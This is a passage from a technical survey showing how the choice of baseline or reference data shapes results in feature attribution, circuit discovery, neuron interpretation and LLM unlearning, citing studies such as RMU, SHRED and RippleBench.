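With both methods, the credits add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, so the baseline determines the total as well as the shares.

At the point (2, 3), the function $f=x_1x_2$ gives the area of a rectangle 2 wide and 3 high. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two methods agree on products like this one. Both assign width a credit of $(x_1-x'_1)(x_2+x'_2)/2$, where $x'$ is the baseline, and the credit for height follows by swapping the subscripts.

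| Baseline rectangle | Difference in area | Credit to width | Credit to height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 × 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 × 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 × 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 × 1 | 2 | −4 | 6 |

Width and height matter equally if the baseline has zero width and height. If the baseline is a 1 × 1 square, height matters more, because it differs from the baseline by 2 and width differs by only 1. If the baseline is 4 wide, width gets negative credit, because the rectangle of interest is narrower. Every row is correct, but each accounts for a different difference in area, so the importance of width is defined only relative to a particular baseline.

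### Attempts to avoid choosing a baseline

One response is to draw baselines at random from a distribution and average the credits. If half the baselines are 0 × 0 and half are 4 × 1, width gets −0.5 and height 4.5. Using the average rectangle, 2 × 0.5, as a single baseline would instead give 0 and 5. The result no longer depends on one arbitrary point, but somebody still has to choose the distribution. For the loan model, the distribution could be all applicants or only approved applicants, and income might matter a lot with the first group as the baseline and little with the second.

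Researchers can also average the model's predictions over all data points that match the features still present, instead of inserting values for the "absent" ones. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which the model computes $y^2$ and ignores a second feature, $x$. In the data, a very rare point has $x=5$ and $y=5$, while all the others have $x=1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2. At the rare point, the method gives $x$ and $y$ the same credit, 11.25 each, because learning that $x$ is 5 reveals that $y$ is 5. In a model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, the averaging method also gave credit to the other seven, while Baseline Shapley gave them none. The averaging method would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses an applicant's sex, although it might suit someone who wants to know what sex reveals about the prediction.

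The Shapley value is provably the only division of credit with certain desirable properties, and people often cite this as a reason to trust the method. But the proof assumes $v(S)$ has already been defined, and the choice of baseline is part of that definition.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines the baseline by an image classifier's output rather than its input. Earlier researchers often used a black image as the baseline, but FRInGe uses the prediction that gives every class the same probability. The method alters the image in small steps that bring the prediction closer to this baseline, and adds up gradients along the way. In tests on six ImageNet classifiers, it clearly improved one quality measure and was competitive on others.

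FRInGe still assumes that equal probabilities mean "no information". About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a uniform prediction gives about a 12% chance that the picture shows a dog. If the dataset had a single class for dogs, the chance would be about 0.1%. Martino and Tschiatschek accept that other references may suit other purposes. The user also has to choose how large each step can be and how strongly to smooth the image. If the steps stop before the prediction is uniform, the credits explain the difference from the prediction at that point.

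To measure how much a concept such as "stripes" affects a classifier, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) tried several baselines in *Best of both worlds*, including black images, neutral predictions and the network's activations with the concept subtracted. They expect the best choice to differ between applications. After surveying 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no additive attribution method is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the reference along with the result.

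### Replacing parts inside the network

The same problem arises in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network computes its outputs. Researchers look for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that carry out a task. They test a component by overwriting its activation and measuring how the output changes, a method called ablation.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reviews the values that can replace a component's activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, as selective pruning does in effect. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input. Suppose a component's activation is 10 on every English sentence. Setting it to zero might ruin the model's English, but replacing it with its mean over English sentences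 would change nothing. Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the dataset, so the choice of dataset determines which information is left in place.

Activation patching usually works in the opposite direction, by restoring information. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activations.
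2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but give one component its stored activation from the clean run.

If the model answers "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, the component matters for distinguishing the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum. The experiment would probably miss a component that detects that the answer should be a place name, because that component does the same thing in both prompts.

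Zhang and Nanda compared this kind of corruption with another common kind, which adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the key words. They tested both on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the middle layers seemed to play a prominent part in recalling facts, and the peak effect was two to five times as high as with replaced names.

Zhang and Nanda also studied indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", patching missed most of these heads. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of patching found all three. They attribute the difference to which information each corruption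 traces through the model.

Some baselines are also worse than others because they disrupt the mechanism that researchers want to study. On clean sentences, the three heads gave an average of 58% of their attention to the right name. With noise, the two names got 26% and 21%. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encounters in normal use, and they recommend replacing names where possible.

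Miller and colleagues tested the full circuit that earlier researchers had proposed for the same task. Those researchers had ablated everything outside the circuit and found that the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller and colleagues found that other reasonable-looking ways of ablating gave scores above 100% or below zero. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and the mean ablation score rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the mean.

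Miller and colleagues used a tiny network, built by hand rather than trained, to show how the ablation method changes which connections belong in a circuit. The network calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection. Resampling replaces the positions with identical ones, so the circuit doesn't need it. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct when grading three search algorithms that rely on resampling, and the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. Graded against the resampling circuit, all three were perfect. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name,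 and mean ablation for finding the mechanism that selects which name.

The same issue affects benchmarks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition whose benchmark supplies a fixed counterfactual (a corrupted version) for every input, so that scores are comparable. *Query Circuits* (2025) objects that this benchmark corrupts multiple-choice questions by relabeling the options from A, B, C and D to 1, 2, 3 and 4. The resulting circuits mostly match labels, whereas the paper's own corruptions reveal how the model connects the question to the content of the options. The competition's entries might therefore all be finding the wrong circuit.

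### Circuits and the datasets that define them

Changing the whole dataset can also change the circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. The variants changed the wording, the complexity or the subject matter. For each pair of variants, they checked whether the circuit found on one also worked on the other, and counted a failure only if the shortfall was larger than sampling noise would explain.

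Although the name of the task was the same throughout, the circuits worked in both directions in 43 of 136 pairs across three models, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

A good score also does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on a mixture of addition and box problems. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the circuits found on each task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Together, the two separate circuits contained 98% of the mixed circuit's connections, so the search had apparently merged two mechanisms. The Pile is also a mixture, so a neuron that is mildly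 active on all of it could have the same average activation as one that is very active on a small part.

The choice of baseline sometimes matters less. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four counterfactual strategies for studying how a protein model detects repeated sequences. They include masking amino acids and swapping them for others that commonly replace them in evolution. Circuits found with the swaps were largely contained in those found with the other strategies. The paper concludes that the choice of strategy affects the circuit's size more than its mechanism.

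### The concept assigned to a neuron

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers often collect the inputs that activate it most and look for a common theme. These inputs stand out only relative to the rest of the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined one neuron in the language model BERT using several collections of text. Among questions from Quora, the neuron responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

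Other neurons also had more than one theme. Across four collections with a total of 624,712 sentences, the team found an average of 2.5 distinct themes per neuron. Both annotators found at least one theme in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets. Each theme correctly describes what activates the neuron most within one collection, but a researcher would be wrong to take it as the neuron's general meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that the themes differ partly because each collection covers a narrow and different part of language.

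A more varied collection might help, so *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws its examples from the Pile, but it notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activations in only one kind of text.

The choice of dataset also changes explanations of image models. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier with two sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels. One was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

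Ramaswamy and colleagues also looked at concept vectors. To make one, a researcher trains a simple classifier to separate a model's activations for images with a concept from its activations for images without it, and uses the separating direction as the vector. The images without the concept are the baseline. For 32 concepts, the vectors from ADE20k and Pascal had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The classifiers separated the images well on both datasets, so poor training doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suspect that it comes from the datasets' content. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. They recommend a dataset that resembles the model's training data, which is a reasonable default for describing a model's normal behaviour.

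### Contrasts borrowed from brain imaging

Some researchers use a neuroscience technique called a localizer to look for "language units" in models. A localizer compares two conditions that differ in one respect and picks out the brain regions that respond more to one than to the other. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) describes a standard version, in which people read well-formed sentences and lists of non-words. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) reports that AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the idea to language models and found a small set of units whose removal seriously impaired performance on language tasks.

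*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) uses a closer contrast, between grammatical sentences and matching ungrammatical ones. It compares each unit's absolute activations on the two sets using a t-statistic (the difference between the two averages relative to their variability) and keeps the top 1% of units. A unit that responds to any meaningful English would score highly against lists of non-words, but perhaps not against ungrammatical sentences, which also contain real words. So "language unit" can mean different things in different studies, just as neuron A in the earlier example counted as a Python neuron only when compared with prose.

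Neuroscientists face the same problem in brain imaging, which has no natural zero. They measure a task's effect by subtracting the activity in a baseline condition, and for a long time many of them used rest. *When Zero Is Not Zero* (Stark and Squire, 2001) showed that rest can be a poor baseline for studies of memory. The medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, was considerably more active during rest than during several simple tasks. Using rest as the baseline could therefore shrink the apparent effect of a memory task, eliminate it or make it negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that activity is 100 during a simple task, 103 during a memory task and 104 at rest. The memory task then appears to raise activity by 3 if the baseline is the simple task, and to lower it by 1 if the baseline is rest.

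*A New Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Localizer for Preoperative Language Mapping* explains why rest is also a problematic baseline for finding language areas before brain surgery. Rest involves no seeing or responding, so subtracting activity at rest doesn't remove the activity those processes cause. And nobody can check what a resting patient is thinking about. General text from the Pile has a similar weakness as a baseline for unlearning because it includes code.

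### A changed question or an unstable answer

When a new baseline gives a different result, the researcher may be asking a different question. This is true in the rectangle example, where the arithmetic is exact and every answer is right. But the measurement may also be unstable, in which case repeating the experiment with the same baseline could change the result too.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this instability by running circuit searches on three language tasks and three models, repeating each search on 100 random resamples of the same data. They compared circuits by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum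 for calling a circuit stable.

This is partly because a connection's importance differs from one input to the next. When the team calculated importance exactly, its standard deviation was often about half its mean. With a common fast approximation, the standard deviation was larger than the mean.

Méloux and colleagues also deliberately varied the strength of the noise they used to corrupt the inputs. The circuits changed with the noise strength, and their overlap was least consistent at a middle level. They treat each strength as a different experiment, since different components may respond to small and large disturbances.

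Their results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct allow a direct comparison of the two effects. The task was to continue a sentence with a year later than the one it mentioned. The reported sizes and overlaps imply the following numbers of shared connections:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Connections in each circuit | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement value, from mean to resampled | Approximation formula | 28 and 16 | 16 |
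| Approximation formula | Replacement value (resampled) | 16 and 17 | At most 4 |

Changing the replacement value changed the quantity being estimated, but the smaller circuit still lay entirely within the larger one. Changing the formula produced an almost entirely different circuit, even though both formulas estimate the same quantity. All three circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of inputs, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one. This is a single task and model, but it shows that two studies with different baselines can get different results for reasons other than the baselines.

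More data and better approximations should reduce instability, although they may not eliminate it if several circuits explain the model's behaviour equally well, and they can't settle which baseline to use. In the earlier example, a larger sample of prose would make neuron A's score of 16 more precise, but the score would fall to 1 only if the researcher chose to include Java and C in the baseline. To test whether the baseline matters for unlearning, a researcher could first redraw samples from the same forget and retain sets, to see how much the ranking of neurons varies by chance, and then switch the retain set. Rai and colleagues used this kind of check when they compared each failure with sampling noise.

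## How the training retain set decides what is protected

Methods such as gradient difference and RMU unlearn by further training, and the training retain set influences every weight update. How well the retain set protects a skill depends mostly on how similar the skill's gradient is to the retain set's.

### Side effects as overlapping gradients

The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient ascent adds a small multiple $\eta$ of the forget set's gradient, $g_F$, to the weights. The loss on any other dataset $D$, with gradient $g_D$, then changes by about

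$$\Delta L(D)\approx\eta\,\langle g_F,g_D\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If it is positive, the loss on $D$ rises along with the loss on the forget set, and if it is zero, the step barely changes the loss on $D$. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to predict the direction and relative size of side effects. The formula describes a single small step, because the gradients change as the weights move.

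Gradient difference also subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the retain set's gradient, $g_R$:

$$\Delta L(D)\approx\eta\,\big(\langle g_F,g_D\rangle-\lambda\langle g_R,g_D\rangle\big)$$

The new term protects $D$ only if $\langle g_R,g_D\rangle$ is positive, meaning a step that improves the model on the retain set would also improve it on $D$.

Suppose a model has two weights, and a researcher wants it to forget Python. The gradients in this invented example are (3, 2) for Python, (1, 0) for Java, (0.9, 0.1) for C and (0, 1) for essays. For each retain set, the researcher chooses $\lambda$ so that the loss on that set stays the same. The last four columns give the change in loss as a multiple of $\eta$.

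| Training retain set | Step | Python | Java | C | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | 13 | 3 | 2.9 | 2 |
| Java, λ = 3 | (0, 2) | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Essays, λ = 2 | (3, 0) | 9 | 3 | 2.7 | 0 |

With either retain set, the researcher could report that the model got worse at Python and lost nothing on the retained data. But the model trained with the Java set also got worse at essays, while the other got worse at Java. Neither set contains C, yet the Java set protects it almost completely because the gradients for Java and C are so similar.

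Protecting Java also limits forgetting more than protecting essays does, since the Python loss rises by only 4 instead of 9. Protecting both would cancel the step, and the model would forget nothing. A real model has billions of weights, so some directions presumably affect Python alone, but unlearning still can't move the weights in any direction that the retain set fully protects.

The Java and essay rows are examples of gradient projection, which removes the part of a step that would change the loss on chosen data. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* proposes a two-phase method. The first phase raises the loss on the forget set while preserving accuracy on retained examples that are less related to it, and the second uses gradient projection to limit the damage to closely related ones.

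A penalty that compares the new model with the original, as in RMU, has no effect at the first step, because the two models are still identical and both the penalty and its gradient are zero. Once forgetting has changed the model's activations or predictions on the retain examples, the penalty starts to counteract those changes.

Kim and colleagues tested the gradient account on TOFU's invented authors, using gradient ascent without a retain term. They took a model that had learned ten facts about each of 20 authors and trained it to forget five of the facts about some of the authors. After 60 steps, the average probability of the right answer had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312 on the targeted facts. It had fallen to 0.624 on the other five facts about the same authors, and to 0.658 on facts about different authors. The untargeted facts about the same authors were therefore only slightly more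 affected than facts about different authors, and the inner products showed the same pattern.

Including facts the model never knew in the forget set can also cause side effects. In a second run, Kim and colleagues added five such facts per author. The probability on the requested facts ended at 0.292, close to the earlier figure, but on different authors it dropped to 0.412. The gradients of the unknown facts had much larger inner products with the retain set's gradient. The researchers think the update damages more general knowledge because there is no specific memory to erase.

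### Which neighbours suffer most

A retain set is most useful if it represents the data that forgetting would otherwise harm. Many researchers assume this is data on a similar subject, and Chang and Lee tested that assumption by comparing three kinds of neighbour set.

Their main experiment removed facts about ten famous people from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The domain set covered people in the same professions. The entity set covered people whose Wikipedia pages linked to a target's page and were linked from it. The third set resembled the forget set only in the form of its questions. GPT-4o wrote questions from Wikipedia passages, and the researchers kept the ones the model could already answer.

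To measure similarity of form, Chang and Lee first had GPT-4o replace names, dates, organizations and titles with a placeholder, so that "When was J. K. Rowling born?" became "When was X born?". They then counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one masked question into the other, a number called the Levenshtein distance:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{distance}}{\text{length of the longer question}}$$

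Two questions count as similar in form if they score 0.75 or above, and as different if they score 0.4 or below. Every question in the domain and entity sets had to be different in form from those in the forget set. Chang and Lee call the measure syntactic, but it tracks wording more than grammar. "When was X born?" scores 0.88 against "Where was X born?" but only 0.56 against "When did X die?"

They tested gradient ascent, NPO, IDK and DPO. IDK trains the model to answer "I don't know", and DPO (direct preference optimization) trains it to prefer such refusals to its original answers. As in their other comparisons, they tuned each method to a similar level of forgetting. The score for each neighbour set averaged four measures: word overlap with the right answer, similarity of meaning to the original output, the right answer's probability and factual agreement. The table gives the percentage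 of the original score lost under each method when it was used without a retain term.

| Method | Entity set | Domain set | Similar form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| IDK | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

Every method did the most damage to questions similar in form to those in the forget set. This was also true in all eight runs of a check that used two training settings per method. The damage was even greater for questions that resembled the forget set in both form and subject.

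Chang and Lee describe the same pattern on TOFU, but the scores in their appendix don't support it. Questions about other authors lost more than questions of similar form under gradient ascent (42% against 35%), IDK (71% against 64%) and DPO (55% against 42%), and both lost 61% under NPO. Each set had only 34 questions, so the TOFU result may be noisy, but the evidence that form matters comes from the experiment with famous people.

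Another test varied the subject of the questions while keeping their form similar. With IDK, questions about people lost 77%, compared with 86% to 91% for questions about companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. If closeness of subject caused the damage, questions about people should have lost more than the others. Gradient ascent and NPO also did more damage outside the human category, but their published scores are identical in all four non-human categories, which suggests a copying error.

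Questions with the same form often ask for the same kind of fact, so form may not be the real cause. A model trained to forget when Rowling was born might weaken whatever it uses to recall birth dates in general. Chang and Lee checked this by having GPT-4o paraphrase each question three times. Questions that were originally similar in form still lost about 9 points more than the others with NPO, but only 2 more with IDK. Chang and Lee conclude that the meaning of the questions contributes to the loss, along with their shared syntax.

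They also found that during gradient ascent on one set of similar questions, gradients grew faster on other similar questions than on questions of different form. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they measured only the size of the gradients. Side effects also depend on direction, since two large gradients at right angles have an inner product of zero.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that further training on harmless data consistently brought forgotten content back when the data's syntax was similar to that content, even if the topic was unrelated. The paper attributes this to aligned representations and gradients. If two datasets have similar gradients, training that worsens or improves the model's performance on one should have the same effect on the other.

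### Protecting one neighbour set and testing on another

Chang and Lee next used each neighbour set as the training retain set and tested the resulting models on all three. They tried two retain terms, the ordinary training loss and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The table shows the average losses over the four methods, calculated from the published scores.

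| Training retain set | Retain term | Entity set | Domain set | Similar form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 58% | 57% | 66% |
| Domain | Ordinary loss | 57% | 55% | 62% |
| Entity | Ordinary loss | 50% | 50% | 61% |
| Similar form | Ordinary loss | 54% | 50% | 47% |
| Domain | KL penalty | 59% | 62% | 64% |
| Entity | KL penalty | 60% | 62% | 67% |
| Similar form | KL penalty | 54% | 54% | 58% |

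Training on questions of similar form protected such questions best. It beat the average of the other two training sets by 14.7 points with the ordinary loss and 7.35 points with the KL penalty. On the other two tests, it did best with the KL penalty and came close to the best with the ordinary loss.

The domain set was surprisingly poor at protecting its own domain. With the ordinary loss, it gave the worst result of the three on domain questions. With the KL penalty, performance on domain questions fell 62%, compared with 57% with no retain term. This is possibly because the researchers tuned every run to a similar level of forgetting. A retain term that resists forgetting may require harder training to reach that level, and the extra training can do more harm than the retain term prevents.

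The advantage of similar form also varied a lot between methods. With gradient ascent and the ordinary loss, the score on similar questions was 0.535 after training on the similar set, compared with 0.239 and 0.287 after training on the others. With NPO and the same loss, training on the similar set gave a score of 0.374, slightly lower than the 0.409 from training on the domain set. Each average in the table therefore combines four quite different results.

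Chang and Lee acknowledge that they studied only facts about entities, in models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Larger models may behave differently. Their measure of form also suits short questions much better than scientific papers or code, so it gives little direct guidance on choosing a retain set when the target is hazardous knowledge.

### Retain text for hazardous knowledge

For that target, Li and colleagues rejected retain text similar to the forget text, though the gradient argument might seem to favour it. They got better results with WikiText, which they attributed to similar retain text making the model relearn what it is supposed to forget.

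The RMU formula shows how such a conflict could arise. Suppose a passage about a dangerous virus and one about ordinary biology produce the same activation, $h_0$, and the model can't tell them apart. The forget term pulls this activation towards the random target $cu$, and the retain term pulls it back towards $h_0$:

$$\|h-cu\|^2+\alpha\|h-h_0\|^2\quad\text{is smallest at}\quad h=\frac{cu+\alpha h_0}{1+\alpha}$$

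Dang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1,200. If the passages overlapped completely, the activation would then move less than a thousandth of the way to the target, and the model would forget almost nothing. Real passages overlap only partly, so the conflict is less severe. A Wikipedia article about football would cause hardly any conflict, but it would do little to stop the model from treating all biology as hazardous.

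The average side effects were small. With Li and colleagues' version of the method, MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5% to 57.0% in Zephyr-7B and from 72.9% to 69.0% in Yi-34B. But most of MMLU's 57 subjects are far from biology and computing. Ashuach and colleagues found that RMU lowered another model's score on school and college biology by nine points.

*Position* (2024) exposed a more general weakness. It replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget text. The right answers stayed the same, but the RMU model's accuracy dropped by nearly 30% on college biology and 28% across MMLU. WikiText probably contains few passages that mix such terms with unrelated material, so training would have done little to preserve the model's normal behaviour on such text.

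Researchers still use general retain sets. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) uses Wikidata, a large collection of facts, to preserve the model's broad knowledge. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) names MMLU as the retain set for WMDP and also uses it for testing. A good MMLU score would be less informative if the retain set had included the same questions.

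A general retain set may not need to be large. In *RA$^2$* (2026), cutting WikiText from 500 examples to 25 did not steadily lower MMLU scores. Data close to the target is harder to replace. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024) argues that existing methods need enough data from the tasks that forgetting is most likely to damage. Such data is often hard to collect, for example when the target is private information or a rare hidden behaviour.

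*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* settled on a mixture after having trouble with WMDP's own forget and retain texts and with WikiText, especially for biology and for methods other than RMU. The suspected cause was that the datasets differed in too many ways. For example, WMDP's biology forget set consists of scientific papers, so a model could do well on the training objective by failing on anything written like a paper, and still answer hazardous multiple-choice questions.

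To remove most of these irrelevant differences, the team had a language model write questions and answers from WMDP's forget and retain texts, so that the hazardous and ordinary material had the same format. They tried several combinations and chose the one with the best trade-off between forgetting and retention. It used the hazardous questions as the forget set, and its retain set was half questions on ordinary material from the same field and half WikiText.

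The two teams were worried about different kinds of similarity, which is why this seems to contradict the finding that retain text should be unlike the forget text. Li and colleagues wanted to avoid shared content that would restore the target knowledge, while the later team wanted to avoid differences in format that the model could use as a shortcut, a form of confounding. An ideal retain set would match the forget set in everything except the target knowledge, but that is difficult to arrange for virology, where much of the ordinary knowledge is also part of the hazardous knowledge.

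### Doing without a retain set

Some researchers prefer not to use a retain set. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) argue that an ideal retain set is often unavailable, and that any retain set will bias the model towards that set's domain. Their method trains only on the forget set and takes its baseline from the tokens in it.

In a sentence such as "Rowling was born on July 31, 1965", the words "was" and "on" are easy to predict, while the date is much harder. SHRED uses this difference as follows:

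1. Run the original model on a forget passage and record the probability of each token. Ignore the first few tokens, which are hard to predict only because the model has seen so little context.
2. Mark a fixed share of the tokens, those with the lowest probabilities, for forgetting.
3. For each marked token, set its probability to zero and rescale the alternatives. To guard against paraphrases, also rule out the model's most likely alternatives.
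4. At all other positions, keep the original model's probabilities.
5. Train the model to match these new probabilities at every position.

Hu and colleagues call the unmarked positions an implicit retain set. These positions represent the ordinary language around the secret, and training penalizes changes there just as it would on a separate dataset. The method is better suited to removing facts, such as names and dates, than skills. In Python code, the colon at the end of a function's first line is highly predictable, so the method would preserve the model's ability to produce it even if the goal were to remove Python.

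The side effects found also depend on what is tested. On Hubble, a benchmark whose models have 8 billion weights, SHRED barely changed MMLU accuracy, which went from 0.501 to 0.512. On the news part of MUSE, a benchmark that uses BBC articles, it reduced word-for-word recall of the forget set from 0.584 to 0.202, close to a retrained model's 0.208. But the score for knowledge of the retained articles fell from 0.552 to 0.389, compared with 0.550 for the retrained model, so the general text inside the forget passages had not protected knowledge of the other news stories.

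CURaTE, the method of Bae and colleagues, places a filter in front of the language model without changing the model's weights. A separate network converts each forget request and each user prompt into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. If the cosine similarity between the prompt and any stored request reaches a threshold $\delta$, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the model answers normally. This suppresses the knowledge but does not remove it from the weights.

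The filter's training data does the work of a retain set. Starting from a public collection of questions, Bae and colleagues had a language model write a paraphrase of each question and a contrasting question with similar wording but a different meaning. For "When was J. K. Rowling born?", a contrasting question might be "Where was J. K. Rowling born?". With $d$ as the distance between two embeddings, the training loss for a pair is

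$$\tfrac12\,d^2\ \text{for a paraphrase},\qquad \tfrac12\max(0,\,m-d)^2\ \text{for a contrasting question}$$

The first formula pulls paraphrases together, and the second pushes contrasting questions at least $m$ apart. The contrasting questions resemble Chang and Lee's neighbours of similar form, but they train the filter on what to let through instead of restraining changes to the language model. One trained filter can handle new forget requests without retain data for them, though it still relies on its designers' view of which differences in meaning matter.

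Both methods still need a baseline for testing. Hu and colleagues define success as forgetting the target while keeping performance on the retain set, even though their training never uses that set. They also compare methods at the points in training with the best trade-off between forgetting and utility, which they can't find without measuring utility. Bae and colleagues test on retained questions, unrelated general knowledge and extra questions that look like the forget set but differ in meaning. They also paraphrase the forget questions, because with $\delta=1$ the filter could otherwise score perfectly by recognizing exact repeats. With $\delta=-1$, the filter would refuse every prompt and still get a perfect forgetting score, and only a test on other prompts would show that the model had become useless.

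## How the test retain set decides which losses are seen

Once unlearning is over, the model's weights are fixed, and a different test retain set changes only the losses that a researcher can find. The loss on any test is a weighted average. If a share $w_k$ of the questions are of kind $k$, and accuracy on that kind falls by $\Delta_k$, the reported loss is

$$\Delta=\sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k$$

Perhaps four of MMLU's 57 subjects (school biology, college biology, virology and medical genetics) are very close to hazardous biology. If an unlearning method lowered the model's score by 15 points on each of these and left the others unchanged, and every subject counted equally, the MMLU score would fall by 60/57, or about one point. Losses on kinds of questions missing from the test don't affect the score at all.

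Several recent benchmarks put more of the weight close to the target, though they differ on what closeness means.

### Accuracy at different distances from the target

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measure closeness by subject. They use the term "ripple effect" for changes that spread from the target to related knowledge. Let $U(\theta,c)$ be the accuracy of a model with weights $\theta$ on questions about concept $c$, let $\theta'$ be the weights after unlearning, and let $d$ be a measure of distance between concepts. The ripple function for a target $c$ is

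$$\mathcal{R}_c(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\big[\,U(\theta,c')-U(\theta',c')\,\big]$$

Averaging the loss of accuracy over all concepts at each distance $x$ from the target gives a curve. An ordinary retain score reduces this curve to one number by averaging over whatever distances the retain set contains.

The team built their test from WMDP's 1,273 biology questions:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, named the topic of each question. This gave 584 topics, such as *Bacillus anthracis*.
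2. A search system found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to each topic, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
3. Claude extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them.

The result was 352,961 different questions. For influenza B virus, the ten nearest articles include those on influenza A and the H3N2 strain. Rhinoviruses come between 50th and 100th place, and herd immunity and DNA sequencing between 250th and 500th. Later articles are mostly unrelated to the topic. The ranking handles words with several meanings poorly, so the neighbours of Agent Orange, the herbicide, include an album of the same name and the blood orange.

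Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model's accuracy was high at every distance from the target. All eight unlearned models did worst near the target, and nearly all recovered as the distance grew. Accuracy recovered smoothly with ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject. The losses were steep and lasted across all distances with gradient difference and with TAR, which prepares the model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge. Earlier researchers had tested the same methods on MMLU and reported only minimal losses.

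Distance may not be the only reason for this contrast. RippleBench tests details from Wikipedia articles, and its human testers got fewer than half of the questions right without seeing the relevant facts. An unlearned model might lose such details before it loses the textbook knowledge in MMLU. Comparing near and far questions within RippleBench is safer, because the same procedure produced them all and human testers found them about equally hard at every distance.

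The curves probably overstate the damage at large distances. Each question appears at nearly eight different distances on average, because an article far from one topic may be close to another. The models had unlearned hazardous biology as a whole, so a question that counts as distant from anthrax may be very close to smallpox. Rinberg and colleagues mention an alternative, using only each question's smallest distance, which would avoid this problem.

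The answer key could also distort the results, because the right answer is B or C in 82% of the questions. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the measured change in accuracy, since both models see the same questions. But a badly damaged model may fall back on one letter, which would score 44% if it were C and 8% if it were D. Two equally broken models could therefore have very different curves. Shuffling the options would solve the problem.

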